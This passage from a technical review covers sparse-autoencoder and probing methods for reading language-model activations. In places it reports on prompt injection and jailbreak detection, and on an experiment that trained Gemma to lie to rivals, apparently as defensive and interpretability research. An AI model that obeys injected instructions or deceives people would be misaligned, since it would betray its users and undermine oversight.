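plus a mirror image in which the inner sum runs over i. It is low when a token's high-level code resembles its neighbour's more than it resembles codes from other texts. With two pairs, codes that match perfectly within each pair and not at all between pairs give log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.31. A code that is the same for every token gives log 2 = 0.69, so the SAE can't minimise the term by never changing its high-level code.

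This term favours whatever neighbouring tokens share and other texts lack, whether or not it relates to meaning. That could be the subject, but also the language, the file format or the author's style. The term applies only during training. Once trained, a Temporal SAE computes each token's code from that token's activation alone.

### What the high-level features contain

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 atoms and an average of 20 active per token. They then trained simple classifiers on the codes of exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, to predict each token's subject area (semantics), the question it came from (context) and its part of speech (syntax). Temporal SAEs did much better than Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on semantics and context, and only slightly worse on syntax. The split between high-level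 and low-level features is only partial. The high-level features hold more information about subject and context, but both groups hold about the same amount about part of speech.

In Pythia, replacing the contrastive term with a plain penalty on differences between neighbours lowered the semantic score by 0.07 and the context score by 0.10. Pairing each token with a random one fewer than 25 tokens earlier raised the context score by 0.11 and lowered the syntax score by 0.10, while the semantic score barely changed (−0.02). Longer-range pairing therefore seems to produce features that identify the particular text rather than capture more of its meaning.

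Temporal SAEs reconstruct activations almost as well as the baselines. They explained 94% of the variance in Pythia and 75% in Gemma, compared with 95% and 75 to 76% for the baselines. It is less certain that their high-level features change more slowly than their low-level ones. Bhalla and colleagues measured each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the jump in the activation, so a lower score means a smoother feature. In Pythia, the high-level features scored 0.09 and the low-level ones 0.17. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports the reverse for its own Temporal SAE on the same model and layer, with 0.18 for the high-level features and 0.11 for the low-level ones. For Gemma, both papers report 0.10 for the high-level features and 0.15 for the low-level ones.

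In an independent comparison, *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model. They used each SAE's codes to match a passage with another from the same document, chosen from 749 candidates, when the two had few words in common. The Temporal SAE put the right passage in its top five 64.1% of the time, the best result for an SAE that encodes single tokens. But an SAE that encodes the average activation of a whole passage, and learns to predict the next or previous passage, reached 77.0%.

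Wang and colleagues also looked for single features that detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan for another. After they removed cue words such as "wait", the Temporal SAE's feature detected under 5% of the backtracking passages, compared with 66% for an SAE that reconstructs passage averages. They also used the codes of the most similar older scientific papers to label new ones. The Temporal SAE was right 74.4% of the time and an ordinary BatchTopK SAE 74.5%, so the temporal loss gave no advantage under this shift in time.

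The safety case study uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the better of two replies by an AI assistant. Bhalla and colleagues searched the first 1,000 examples of the part about harmful requests for features that were more active in the rejected replies. Some were expected, such as "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions". Others, such as "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language", led them to a flaw in the data. Raters often preferred a short, irrelevant reply to a long, harmful one, and rejected replies averaged 49 tokens while chosen ones averaged 38. A model trained on these preferences could learn to be brief or unhelpful instead of harmless.

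This finding is useful, though counting tokens would also have revealed the difference in length. The top 15 features also included "phone numbers" and "the word the", so someone still has to pick out the informative ones. In a second study of 30 features in Gemma, steering with high-level features changed the subject of the text and kept it more coherent than steering with Matryoshka features did. At high strengths, steering with Matryoshka features often made the model repeat tokens.

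### Does a feature's signal outlast its firing?

Temporal SAEs decide before training which features should last. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* first tests whether features of ordinary SAEs already do. Let p_j(t) = d_j·x_t be the component of the activation along atom j. The persistence of feature j after τ tokens is

R_j(τ) = (E[p_j(t+τ) | j fired at t] − E[p_j]) / (E[p_j(t) | j fired at t] − E[p_j])

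A value of 1 means that the component is still as far above its average as it was when the feature fired, and 0 means that it has returned to its average. The control text joins sentences from different documents, so each sentence still makes sense but the topic keeps changing. In the power-law fits described earlier, R_j falls much more slowly on natural text than on this control.

R_j doesn't show whether a signal continues or stops and returns. For example, an article about cars mentions cars repeatedly, and each mention can make the same feature fire again. Averaged over many texts, these repeated firings look the same as a continuous signal.

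The second experiment extends the one-token correction described earlier to a lag of τ tokens, with one learned weight w_j for each feature of a fixed SAE:

x̂_t = b + D z_t + D(w ⊙ z_{t−τ})

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The weights come from 200 documents and the test uses 100 others. The gain shrinks with distance, to 0.1 to 0.2% of the error at 32 tokens in Pythia and 0.02% at 16 tokens in Gemma. Codes from the shuffled text made reconstruction very slightly worse, so the gain requires the document's real context. At a lag of one token, between 76 and 91% of the weights were positive, depending on the model and SAE.

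The signal along an atom lasts for hundreds of tokens, but using past codes removes less than 1% of the error, presumably because the SAE can recover most of this signal from the current activation. This small improvement may come from features that are still present but too weak to be among the 20 or so that the SAE keeps.

### A separate timescale for each feature

A Persistent SAE computes an ordinary sparse code z_t and adds it to a running state m_t, from which the decoder reconstructs the activation:

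m_j(t) = ρ_j m_j(t−1) + (1 − ρ_j) z_j(t)

x̂_t = b + D m_t

Training fits the persistence ρ_j, between 0 and 0.999, along with the dictionary. When a feature stops firing, its state is multiplied by ρ_j at each token. If the state is 5 when the feature stops, ten tokens later it is about 0.000000007 (5 × 0.13¹⁰) for ρ_j = 0.13 and about 2.2 (5 × 0.92¹⁰) for ρ_j = 0.92.

The first value is typical for Pythia-160M, where the median ρ is about 0.13 and only 5% of features exceed roughly 0.44. Most features therefore retain almost nothing after a token or two. The second value belongs to the slowest Gemma feature among the paper's examples, which responds to cosmology. When all features had to share one value, training set it to about 0.04, which is almost no memory. Larger models had slower features, with a median of 0.34 in Pythia-12B.

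In the notation x ≈ b_s + D_s z, the earlier text changes only the offset, which becomes b + D(ρ ⊙ m_{t−1}). The directions stay fixed, as in Temporal Feature Analysis.

The state has about 500 nonzero entries per token, compared with about 20 in an ordinary code. The paper therefore also measures how much variance each method explains when the decoder can read only the 20 largest entries:

| Method | Pythia, all entries | Pythia, 20 entries | Gemma, all entries | Gemma, 20 entries |
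|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.729 | 0.717 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.910 | 0.907 | 0.707 | 0.694 |
| Temporal SAE | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.702 | 0.681 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.933 | 0.921 | 0.725 | 0.689 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.913 | 0.238 | 0.623 | 0.294 |

Memory has little effect on reconstruction. Temporal Feature Analysis does worst in Gemma, even with all entries. It may have been undertrained, because its attention layer has about a billion parameters and it trained on half as many tokens here as in the original work.

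The fastest half of the features were the easiest to describe. Their descriptions scored 0.93 in Pythia and 0.89 in Gemma, compared with 0.84 and 0.79 for the slowest 1%. Slow features tended to respond to broad subjects, such as cancer research or ethnic conflict, while fast ones responded to particular strings, such as "U.S. Pat. No."

To test whether slow features track the subject, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* joins MMLU passages from different subjects and trains a classifier to name the current one. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On Gemma:

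| Code | 1% of features | All features |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE, random features | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Running average of BatchTopK codes (ρ = 0.9), random features | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE, random features | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest features | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The second row is the kind of control that the studies of Temporal Feature Analysis lacked. With all features available, a plain running average tracks the subject better than the Persistent SAE, although it explains at most a third of the variance. The Persistent SAE's advantage is that it gathers most of its information about the subject in 164 features, which can be found without labels. Part of that advantage may come from slow features firing more often than random ones. Ranking the ordinary SAE's features by how often they fire would test this.

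The paper also applies slow features to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. Gemma-2-2B processed records of another model's work, and a classifier learned to detect an injection from Gemma's state at the end of the untrusted text. On later tokens, the same classifier's performance fell towards chance with fast features and ordinary SAEs, but slow features kept a clearer signal for up to 350 tokens. Adding the slow features' direction to the activation also made Gemma more likely to answer that an injection had occurred.

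The memory probably contributes little after 350 tokens. With ρ = 0.92, about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of it remains, and keeping half would take a ρ of 0.998. Unless some features decay far more slowly than the published examples, the signal must come from features that fire again because Gemma's activations still carry traces of the injection. The paper suggests that both sources contribute.

### When the text changes abruptly

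Both methods favour continuity, but they should react differently when it breaks. Suppose the activation has been 4d₁ for a long time and suddenly becomes 4d₃, as when a document about law is followed by one about chemistry. A Temporal SAE can switch at the first new token, because its code depends only on the current activation. In a Persistent SAE where both features have persistence ρ, the state n tokens after the change is

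4ρⁿ on d₁ and 4(1 − ρⁿ) on d₃

The old feature is too strong by 4ρⁿ and the new one too weak by the same amount, so the squared error is 2ρ²ⁿ times the activation's squared length. With ρ = 0.13, this is 3% at the first new token. With ρ = 0.92, it is 169%, which is worse than the 100% error from outputting zero, and it is still 38% after ten tokens. The encoder can't compensate, because its input is only the current activation and not the state. A ρ that dropped when the activation changed sharply would solve this, but each ρ_j is fixed after training.

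A change of speaker is harder to handle with fixed timescales. The topic usually continues, so a good code would keep the topic feature and replace the speaker feature immediately. A speaker feature may last for hundreds of tokens and then end within one. A high ρ makes it update late at every turn, while a low ρ requires the SAE to detect the speaker again at each token, which works as long as the activations still encode who is speaking.

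When a text switches from English to Korean in the middle of an explanation, the features for its subject should stay active while those for its language change. Neither method trains for this. Nearly all neighbouring tokens in the training data share a language, so separate features for chemistry in English and chemistry in Korean can satisfy the contrastive term. Those features would change at the switch even though the subject stayed the same.

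The published tests cover only changes of topic or scene. Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The most active Temporal SAE features mostly changed between passages, but some kept firing in unrelated ones. Since a Temporal SAE has no memory, these features reflect something in the current activation, possibly earlier text that the model still represents. In a Persistent SAE, a lingering feature could also come from the decoder's state, and comparing m_j with p_j would distinguish the two sources.

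*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) reports a tougher test on Pythia-160M, using six short texts that switch between scenes, such as a football goal, a rainstorm and a library. The test's boundary score is high when codes are similar within a scene and differ between scenes. The Temporal SAE averaged 0.107, while the paper's own method, which summarises all the activations so far, averaged 0.643. On the three texts with detailed results, the Temporal SAE scored 0.10 to 0.18, an ordinary SAE scored 0.02 to 0.06, and a simple average of the last four activations scored 0.20 to 0.33.

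*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* joins one sentence from each of four subjects and compares the average similarity of tokens within and between sentences. The difference was 0.57 for the slow features' state and 0.14 for the Temporal SAE's high-level features. It was 0.03 for the same slow features before averaging over time, so nearly all of the separation comes from the running average, which makes nearby tokens alike whatever the text is about. The test uses a single sequence and doesn't measure the delay after each join, which would require plotting the reconstruction error against the number of tokens since the change.

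## Conversations that reverse a "factuality" direction

Temporal and Persistent SAEs let a feature's strength vary along a text but keep its direction fixed, and people usually assume that its meaning stays fixed too. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction along which true answers score higher than false ones at the start of a conversation but lower on some questions by the end. The direction's meaning seems to have changed while the direction itself stayed the same, which would be the hardest kind of change to detect. But its meaning may not have changed, depending on what the direction measured at the start.

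### Fitting the direction and scoring it

The main experiments use Gemma 3 27B-IT, an open chat model from Google. Lampinen and colleagues used a language model to write yes/no questions about basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and about Gemma itself ("Are you a large language model?"). They also used it to write a second version of each question with the opposite correct answer, so that a classifier could not do well just by detecting the word "Yes", and then removed ambiguous questions by hand.

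They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the residual stream x at the answer token. A logistic regression on 90% of the questions then learned a direction w and an offset c that predict whether answer a to question q is factual:

φ(q, a) = w·x + c

p(factual) = 1 / (1 + e^(−φ))

To follow a conversation, they kept w fixed, asked the questions after different numbers of turns, and computed the margin:

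margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)], summed over the questions

The offset c cancels, and so does any shift that moves both answers to a question equally. A general pull towards "Yes" also cancels if the set is balanced, because it raises the margin on half of the questions and lowers it equally on the rest. A negative margin therefore means that true and false answers have moved relative to each other.

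Suppose a set has two questions, with these scores before and after a conversation in which the model says that it is conscious:

| Question (correct answer) | Before: correct, wrong | Difference | After: correct, wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you experience qualia? (No) | 3, −2 | 5 | −2, 1 | −3 |
| Are you software without feelings? (Yes) | 2, −1 | 3 | −1, −2 | 1 |
| Margin | | 8 | | −2 |

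The margin turns negative even though the answers to the second question are still in the right order, so a negative margin doesn't mean that every question reversed.

### Opposite day

The first experiment uses a three-turn script. The user announces that it is opposite day, and the model plays along by replying that it isn't. Two sample answers follow, including the claim that the Earth is larger than the sun. After the announcement, the direction was much worse at separating true answers from false ones, and after the samples it ranked false answers above true ones. A direction for ethics, fitted the same way, also reversed.

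Gemma's own answers also changed, from 99% correct on the general questions with no earlier text to 11.8% on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction tracked the answer the model treats as appropriate, which is normally the true one. They therefore added opposite-day versions of the training questions, still labelled by truth, and refitted w so that it would separate true from false answers even when the model's answers reversed. The remaining factuality experiments use the refitted direction, although the original one gave similar results on the main conversations.

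### Conversations, arguments and stories

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had written the replies. One was an excerpt from a published conversation with another model about that model's consciousness. In the other, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The second conversation matters because the correct answers to questions about a model's consciousness are disputed.

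Generic facts largely kept their place along the direction in both conversations, while the answers to questions about the conversation's own subject reversed. Gemma's accuracy, in percent, followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
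| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The drop in the identity score after the chakras conversation makes sense, since the model had called itself a god, which is a claim about its identity. The percentages are consistent with sets of only 22 questions about consciousness and 18 about chakras. The results show that a reversal can happen, but there are too few questions and conversations to estimate how often.

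Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the direction classified generic questions in these same conversations, which also favours stable generic facts. This probably matters little, because the results were similar at every layer once factuality became reliably decodable, at around layer 24 to 26.

The margin also reversed when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where Gemma's replies required it. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on using another model's words.

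The margin can also move back after it shifts. In a script where two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, it swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. In the chakras conversation, adding one exchange in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies moved the margin substantially back towards the correct answers, but didn't make it positive.

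Stories had a much weaker effect than conversations. The margin barely changed after Gemma had supposedly written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that playing a role matters more than the content. However, the assistant also made claims over several turns in the conversations, while each story was one long reply. A conversation in which the user makes the same claims and the assistant only asks questions would be a useful control.

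Gemma's 12B version changed in similar but somewhat weaker ways, and the 4B version changed little, perhaps because it uses context less well. Qwen3 14B, from another model family, showed reversals on opposite day for both factuality and ethics. The researchers couldn't use it for the conversations because it got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right even without earlier text.

They also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction without labels by requiring consistent scores for the two answers to a question. Of 100 runs, they kept the 70 that correctly classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions with no earlier text. After a long conversation, these directions often did worse than chance even on generic questions, so fitting without labels made the problem worse.

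### Steering before and after a conversation

The factuality direction comes from a token that already contains the answer, so changing the activation there can't change that answer. To steer the model, Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token before the answer to predict whether the answer is "Yes" or "No". With no earlier text, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to say "Yes", as intended. After the chakras conversation, it made "Yes" less likely on questions about chakras. On the consciousness questions, its effect was similar before and after the conversation.

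A reversed steering effect isn't enough to show that a direction has changed its meaning. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes 15 combinations of model and concept where a direction detects the concept well but adding it has the opposite of the intended effect. Such a permanent inversion can't explain the chakras result, because the same vector worked as intended without the conversation, but ordinary variation between prompts might explain it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that few SAE features have a consistent effect along one direction, and that steering can vary between prompts or oppose the intended direction.

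### Has truth moved to another direction?

One reading of the reversal is that the model still distinguishes true from false answers, but along a new direction. Let v be the activation for the correct answer minus the activation for the wrong one. The question contributes

w·v = ‖w‖ ‖v‖ cos θ

to the margin, where θ is the angle between w and v. If v turns from 0 to 60 degrees away from w, its contribution halves. It has to turn past 90 degrees to become negative.

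Context changes the direction of such vectors. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) computed the difference between activations for true and false completions in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, once with a relevant passage in the context and once without. The two difference vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and most closely aligned in the middle layers, but never pointed in exactly the same direction. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned rotated the vector more than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradicting passages rotated it 13 to 22 degrees more than random text did.

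But an average angle doesn't show whether a fixed probe's predictions would reverse, and random text also rotated the vector. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that truth probes often respond to context that shouldn't affect whether a statement is true.

The bigger problem for this reading is that the same w still ranked true answers about generic science facts above false ones in the same conversation. If the direction had changed its meaning for everything, that ranking would have reversed too, so any change would have to be specific to the subject of the conversation.

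### Does the direction follow a role?

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model adopts a role and its representations change to match it. This fits the swings during the argument, the partial return after the self-criticism and the weak effect of stories. It also explains why replayed text has as much effect as Gemma's own, since both indicate which role to continue.

Adopting a role doesn't always reverse the direction, though. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, and tested it on false statements that people of the time believed, such as that light travels through an "aether". A system prompt made the model claim the right identity every time, but its scores on a truth probe shifted only slightly in favour of these beliefs and didn't reverse.

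Even training the model on answers written in character moved the period beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. More intensive character training moved them by 0.12. Training that made the model broadly misaligned moved false statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities by 0.28.

The two studies differ in their models, probes and subjects, so they don't directly contradict each other. One plausible reason their results differ is that a persona prompt describes a character, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' conversations contain the assistant's own claims over several turns. Computing the margin for the historical personas in Gemma, with and without such turns, would test this.

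### Did the probe ever isolate factuality?

The direction may also have measured something other than factuality from the start. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, illustrates this with a game in which a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same with allies, so a probe fitted only on those cases could be tracking either one. If it tracks the prescribed answer, it ranks the true bits backwards with rivals, where the two are always opposite.

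Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. Each prompt states a bit, and a probe's score is the probability that it ranks a case with bit 1 above a case with bit 0, so 0.5 is chance. A probe fitted on allies scored 0.006 on rivals, an almost complete reversal. A probe fitted on both scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them, though this probe also had about twice as many training examples. It might be reading a retained copy of the bit from the prompt.

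A probe that does well on ordinary cases can still reverse on others. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every held-out ally case correctly, but on the same set of rival cases one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Adding opposite day to the training data separates truth from the prescribed answer, much as adding rivals does. But truth still matches what the speaker believes, because someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers. In all of Lampinen and colleagues' training data, a true answer is also one the speaker would privately accept. The consciousness and chakras conversations are the first cases where the truth and the speaker's belief differ, and in those the direction follows the speaker's belief.

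This seems the most likely explanation. It matches the role-playing account of what the direction tracks, but adds that the direction tracked this all along. Steering vectors may be similarly ambiguous. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) averaged the differences between correct and wrong answers over 80 pairs of questions. In the projection studied, vectors from questions where the model leaned towards the correct answer pointed the opposite way from vectors where it leaned towards the wrong one.

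A direct test would be to fit a new probe on questions about the subjects of many conversations, asked both before and after each conversation, and evaluate it on conversations it hasn't seen. If the new probe worked on those, the model would still represent truth linearly, but along a different direction from the one the old probe used. The existing question sets are too small for this test, because a classifier with thousands of dimensions can separate a few dozen points however they are labelled.

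### What a reversal means for a dictionary

Lampinen and colleagues extend their worry to SAEs by argument. They point out that people usually interpret an SAE feature as having the same meaning throughout a text, which their results suggest may be wrong. But w is a probe, not an atom, and a probe can reverse while every atom keeps its meaning. Writing the activation as a reconstruction plus an error e, each question contributes

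w·v = Σ_j (z_j⁺ − z_j⁻)(w·d_j) + w·(e⁺ − e⁻)

where + marks the correct answer and − the wrong one. Suppose d₁ is active when an answer agrees with the textbook and d₂ when the speaker stands by it, and w has a dot product of 1 with each. Before the conversation, the correct answer has the code (2, 2) and the wrong one (0, 0), which contributes 4. Afterwards the codes are (2, 0) and (0, 3), and the contribution is −1. The dictionary is still right, and the textbook atom still identifies the correct answer.

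The explanations therefore require different fixes. If the model now represents truth along a new direction, the dictionary needs another atom, or different atoms in different contexts. If the model has adopted a role, the atoms can stay the same, but one labelled "true" may need to be relabelled "true according to the speaker". If the label was wrong from the start, retraining the dictionary wouldn't help, and researchers would have to check labels on texts where the truth and the speaker's view differ.

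Adding a role atom would not be enough for a linear probe to identify true answers. Let s be 1 if the speaker accepts an answer and −1 if not, and let r be 1 if the speaker's view of the subject is accurate and −1 if it is the reverse of the truth. Then the answer is true when s × r = 1. A probe αs + βr needs a positive α to rank answers correctly when r = 1 and a negative α when r = −1, so no single α works. A local model could use a different sign in each region if generic and conversation-relevant answers fall in different regions.

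Nobody appears to have tested SAE features or local models on Lampinen and colleagues' conversations. In the closest work, *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features that distinguish a model's default assistant from characters it plays and stories it writes. In Llama-3.1-8B, one feature was active in nearly all of the role-play and story samples but in none of the single-turn assistant replies. Steering against it made the model describe a character from outside instead of speaking as one.

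In 12 emotional conversations without a request for role-play, this feature started at zero and reached its usual role-play level by the fourth turn, while in 12 neutral conversations it stayed close to zero. A fixed dictionary can therefore represent a gradual change of role as a change in one coefficient. The feature was also active in stories, so it can't by itself explain why stories barely changed the factuality margin, unless it switches off once the story ends. Danilov and colleagues didn't measure factuality, and they studied a 4B version of Gemma, the size at which Lampinen and colleagues found little change.

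Fitting the probe to SAE codes also leaves it unclear whether the direction tracks truth or the model's preferred answer. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) fits a sparse truth direction to the codes of neutral prompts that ask whether a claim is correct. On such prompts, truth and the preferred answer will usually coincide, as they did in Lampinen and colleagues' first fit.

Researchers could use the formula for w·v in a more informative experiment, encoding the "Yes" and "No" tokens before and after the chakras conversation and calculating how much each atom contributes to the margin. If a few recognisable atoms for role or endorsement account for the reversal, the fixed dictionary still works, but if most of the reversal comes from the error term, the dictionary is missing whatever changed.

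## How a fixed dictionary performs on new kinds of input

The factuality direction that reversed in conversations was a classifier fitted to raw activations. In 2025, two groups tested language-model classifiers that use only a few dictionary atoms, and mostly found them less reliable on new inputs than classifiers fitted to raw activations. Using few atoms might have been expected to help, because it gives a classifier fewer ways to exploit accidental patterns in its training data.

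### Classifiers on atoms and on raw activations

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. The baseline was logistic regression on Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text. The SAE version picked the 16 or 128 atoms whose average coefficients differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those coefficients. The researchers scored classifiers by AUC, the probability of ranking a positive example above a negative one.

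Even without distribution shift, the SAE gave no advantage. An SAE classifier performed best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE classifiers to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score.

They then tested eight of the tasks on 300 shifted examples each. Two tasks used harder grammar and logical entailment tests, three changed the language, and three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on raw activations generally generalized better.

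One possible reason is that the SAE classifiers relied on atoms that only happened to fit the training data. To test this on three tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight atoms by the relevance of their descriptions, then dropped the least relevant ones. Going from eight atoms to one raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, much less than the losses from the shift. On the third, the AUC seems to have fallen by 0.077. The paper reports an increase, but also concludes that this task needs all eight atoms.

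The atoms can also fail to generalize to new kinds of input. One atom, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. It wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The atom's meaning hadn't changed, but its description had always been too broad, which couldn't be discovered from English text alone.

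This doesn't show that the dictionary has no atom for the French phrase. A classifier on codes computes Σ w_j z_j, and training on English gives it no reason to put weight on an atom that fires only in French. A classifier v on raw activations instead computes

v·x = v·b + Σ_j z_j (v·d_j) + v·e

where e is the reconstruction error. An atom that never fired in training still contributes here, in proportion to its overlap with v. Suppose the English and French atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and v points along the English one. A French coefficient of 5 then adds 3 to the raw classifier's score and nothing to the score of the classifier on codes. If models represent related things along similar directions, the code discards a similarity that helps with generalization. This could explain some of the results, and measuring the overlaps would be an easy check.

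Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one task in more depth, detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their 4,046 training prompts included jailbreaks (text meant to get past a model's refusals) and harmless requests about harmful text, such as counting its words. The 3,850 shifted test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and harmless requests.

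A linear classifier on raw activations had an AUC of 0.999 on the shifted prompts. Classifiers that used a single dictionary atom couldn't fit the training set. Classifiers that used about 20 atoms fitted it and did well on ordinary test prompts, but did distinctly worse on the shifted ones.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the SAE's full reconstruction, with no limit on the number of atoms. Its AUC was 0.002 lower than with raw activations on ordinary test prompts, but 0.048 lower on shifted ones. The reconstruction therefore loses information that matters much more for shifted prompts, so the small number of atoms can't be the whole problem. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data narrowed the 0.048 gap only to 0.039.

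The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the researchers had used one to clean the data. They noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions because an SAE atom for question marks separated the classes well. They removed such differences before comparing the methods. Without that cleaning, the classifier on raw activations might have relied on question marks too.

In a comment on these results, Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse classifiers generalize better. He thought the experiments test whether rules that depend on a few reasonable concepts generalize well, and that this isn't really a claim about SAEs. He would accept a test where people rely on their understanding to choose which atoms a classifier may use. The pruning by Kantamneni and colleagues is close to that test, but it used a language model instead of a person, and it helped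 only a little. Marks's objection also doesn't apply to the classifier on full reconstructions, because that classifier wasn't sparse.

### A vision study with mixed results

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, report that SAEs improve generalization. They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using either the output of an image model or the SAE code of that output. The shifted test sets contain new photographs (V2), pencil sketches (Sketch), photographs chosen to be difficult (A), and art such as paintings and cartoons (R). The accuracies, in percent, were:

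| Image model and input | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, raw | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2, SAE | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP, raw | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP, SAE | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |
| ResNet, raw | 80.1 | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
| ResNet, SAE | 78.3 | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 |

The table only weakly supports the claim. The SAE helped in five of the twelve shifted comparisons and hurt in seven. Even for DINOv2, where it did best, it lowered the average over the shifted sets by 0.9 points, because an 8.8-point loss on art outweighed the three gains. CLIP's 2.4-point gain on new photographs is about the same as its gain on ordinary ImageNet, so it probably has little to do with shift.

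The gains on sketches and difficult photographs may still be real, and the set-up differs from the language studies in ways that favour the SAE. The classifiers could use all the atoms, which numbered eight times the dimensions of the image model's output, so their performance did not depend on selecting the right few. Olson and colleagues also trained the SAEs on ImageNet itself, which they suspect made its classes easier to predict. The language studies used general-purpose SAEs, apart from the fine-tuned versions.

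The baselines were also weaker. Olson and colleagues used the same training settings for all classifiers, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each method. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might raise the baseline scores. However, SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty did about as well as the raw outputs, so the larger number of features alone can't explain the gains.

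### New combinations of known features

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study compositional shift, in which every feature is familiar but some combinations are new. This is simpler than a change of language or artistic style, which alters many things at once. They generate artificial activations from known features, so they know both the correct dictionary and the correct code.

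A linear classifier can fail here even if the model represents every feature linearly. Suppose three features have strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃ between 0 and 1, at most two are active at once, and activations have only two dimensions:

x = z₁(1, 0) + z₂(0, 1) + z₃(−1, −1)

The task is to tell whether z₁ is above 0.5, which a linear rule can do given the three strengths. In the training data, features 1 and 2 occur together, as do features 2 and 3, but features 1 and 3 never do.

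In the training data, z₁ is above 0.5 exactly when the first coordinate x₁ is, so a linear classifier can classify every example correctly. But when z₁ = 0.8 and z₃ = 0.6, the activation is (0.2, −0.6), and the classifier wrongly outputs no because feature 3 has cancelled most of feature 1 in the first coordinate. If both strengths are uniformly distributed, the classifier misses three quarters of the positive cases in which features 1 and 3 are both active.

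Retraining the linear classifier on all three combinations wouldn't fix this. The activations (0.6, 1) and (−0.4, −1) both have z₁ = 0.6, while the point halfway between them, (0.1, 0), has z₁ = 0.1. Any straight boundary with the first two on its positive side has the third there too. The correct formula bends:

z₁ = max(0, x₁, x₁ − x₂)

Sparse coding handles the bend, since the only non-negative code with at most two active features that produces (0.2, −0.6) is z₁ = 0.8 and z₃ = 0.6.

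Bends like this can be avoided with enough dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering a million features, with 100 active at once, requires about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, ignoring constant factors. Many language models have a few thousand dimensions, which is between these two figures.

### A poor dictionary or a poor encoder

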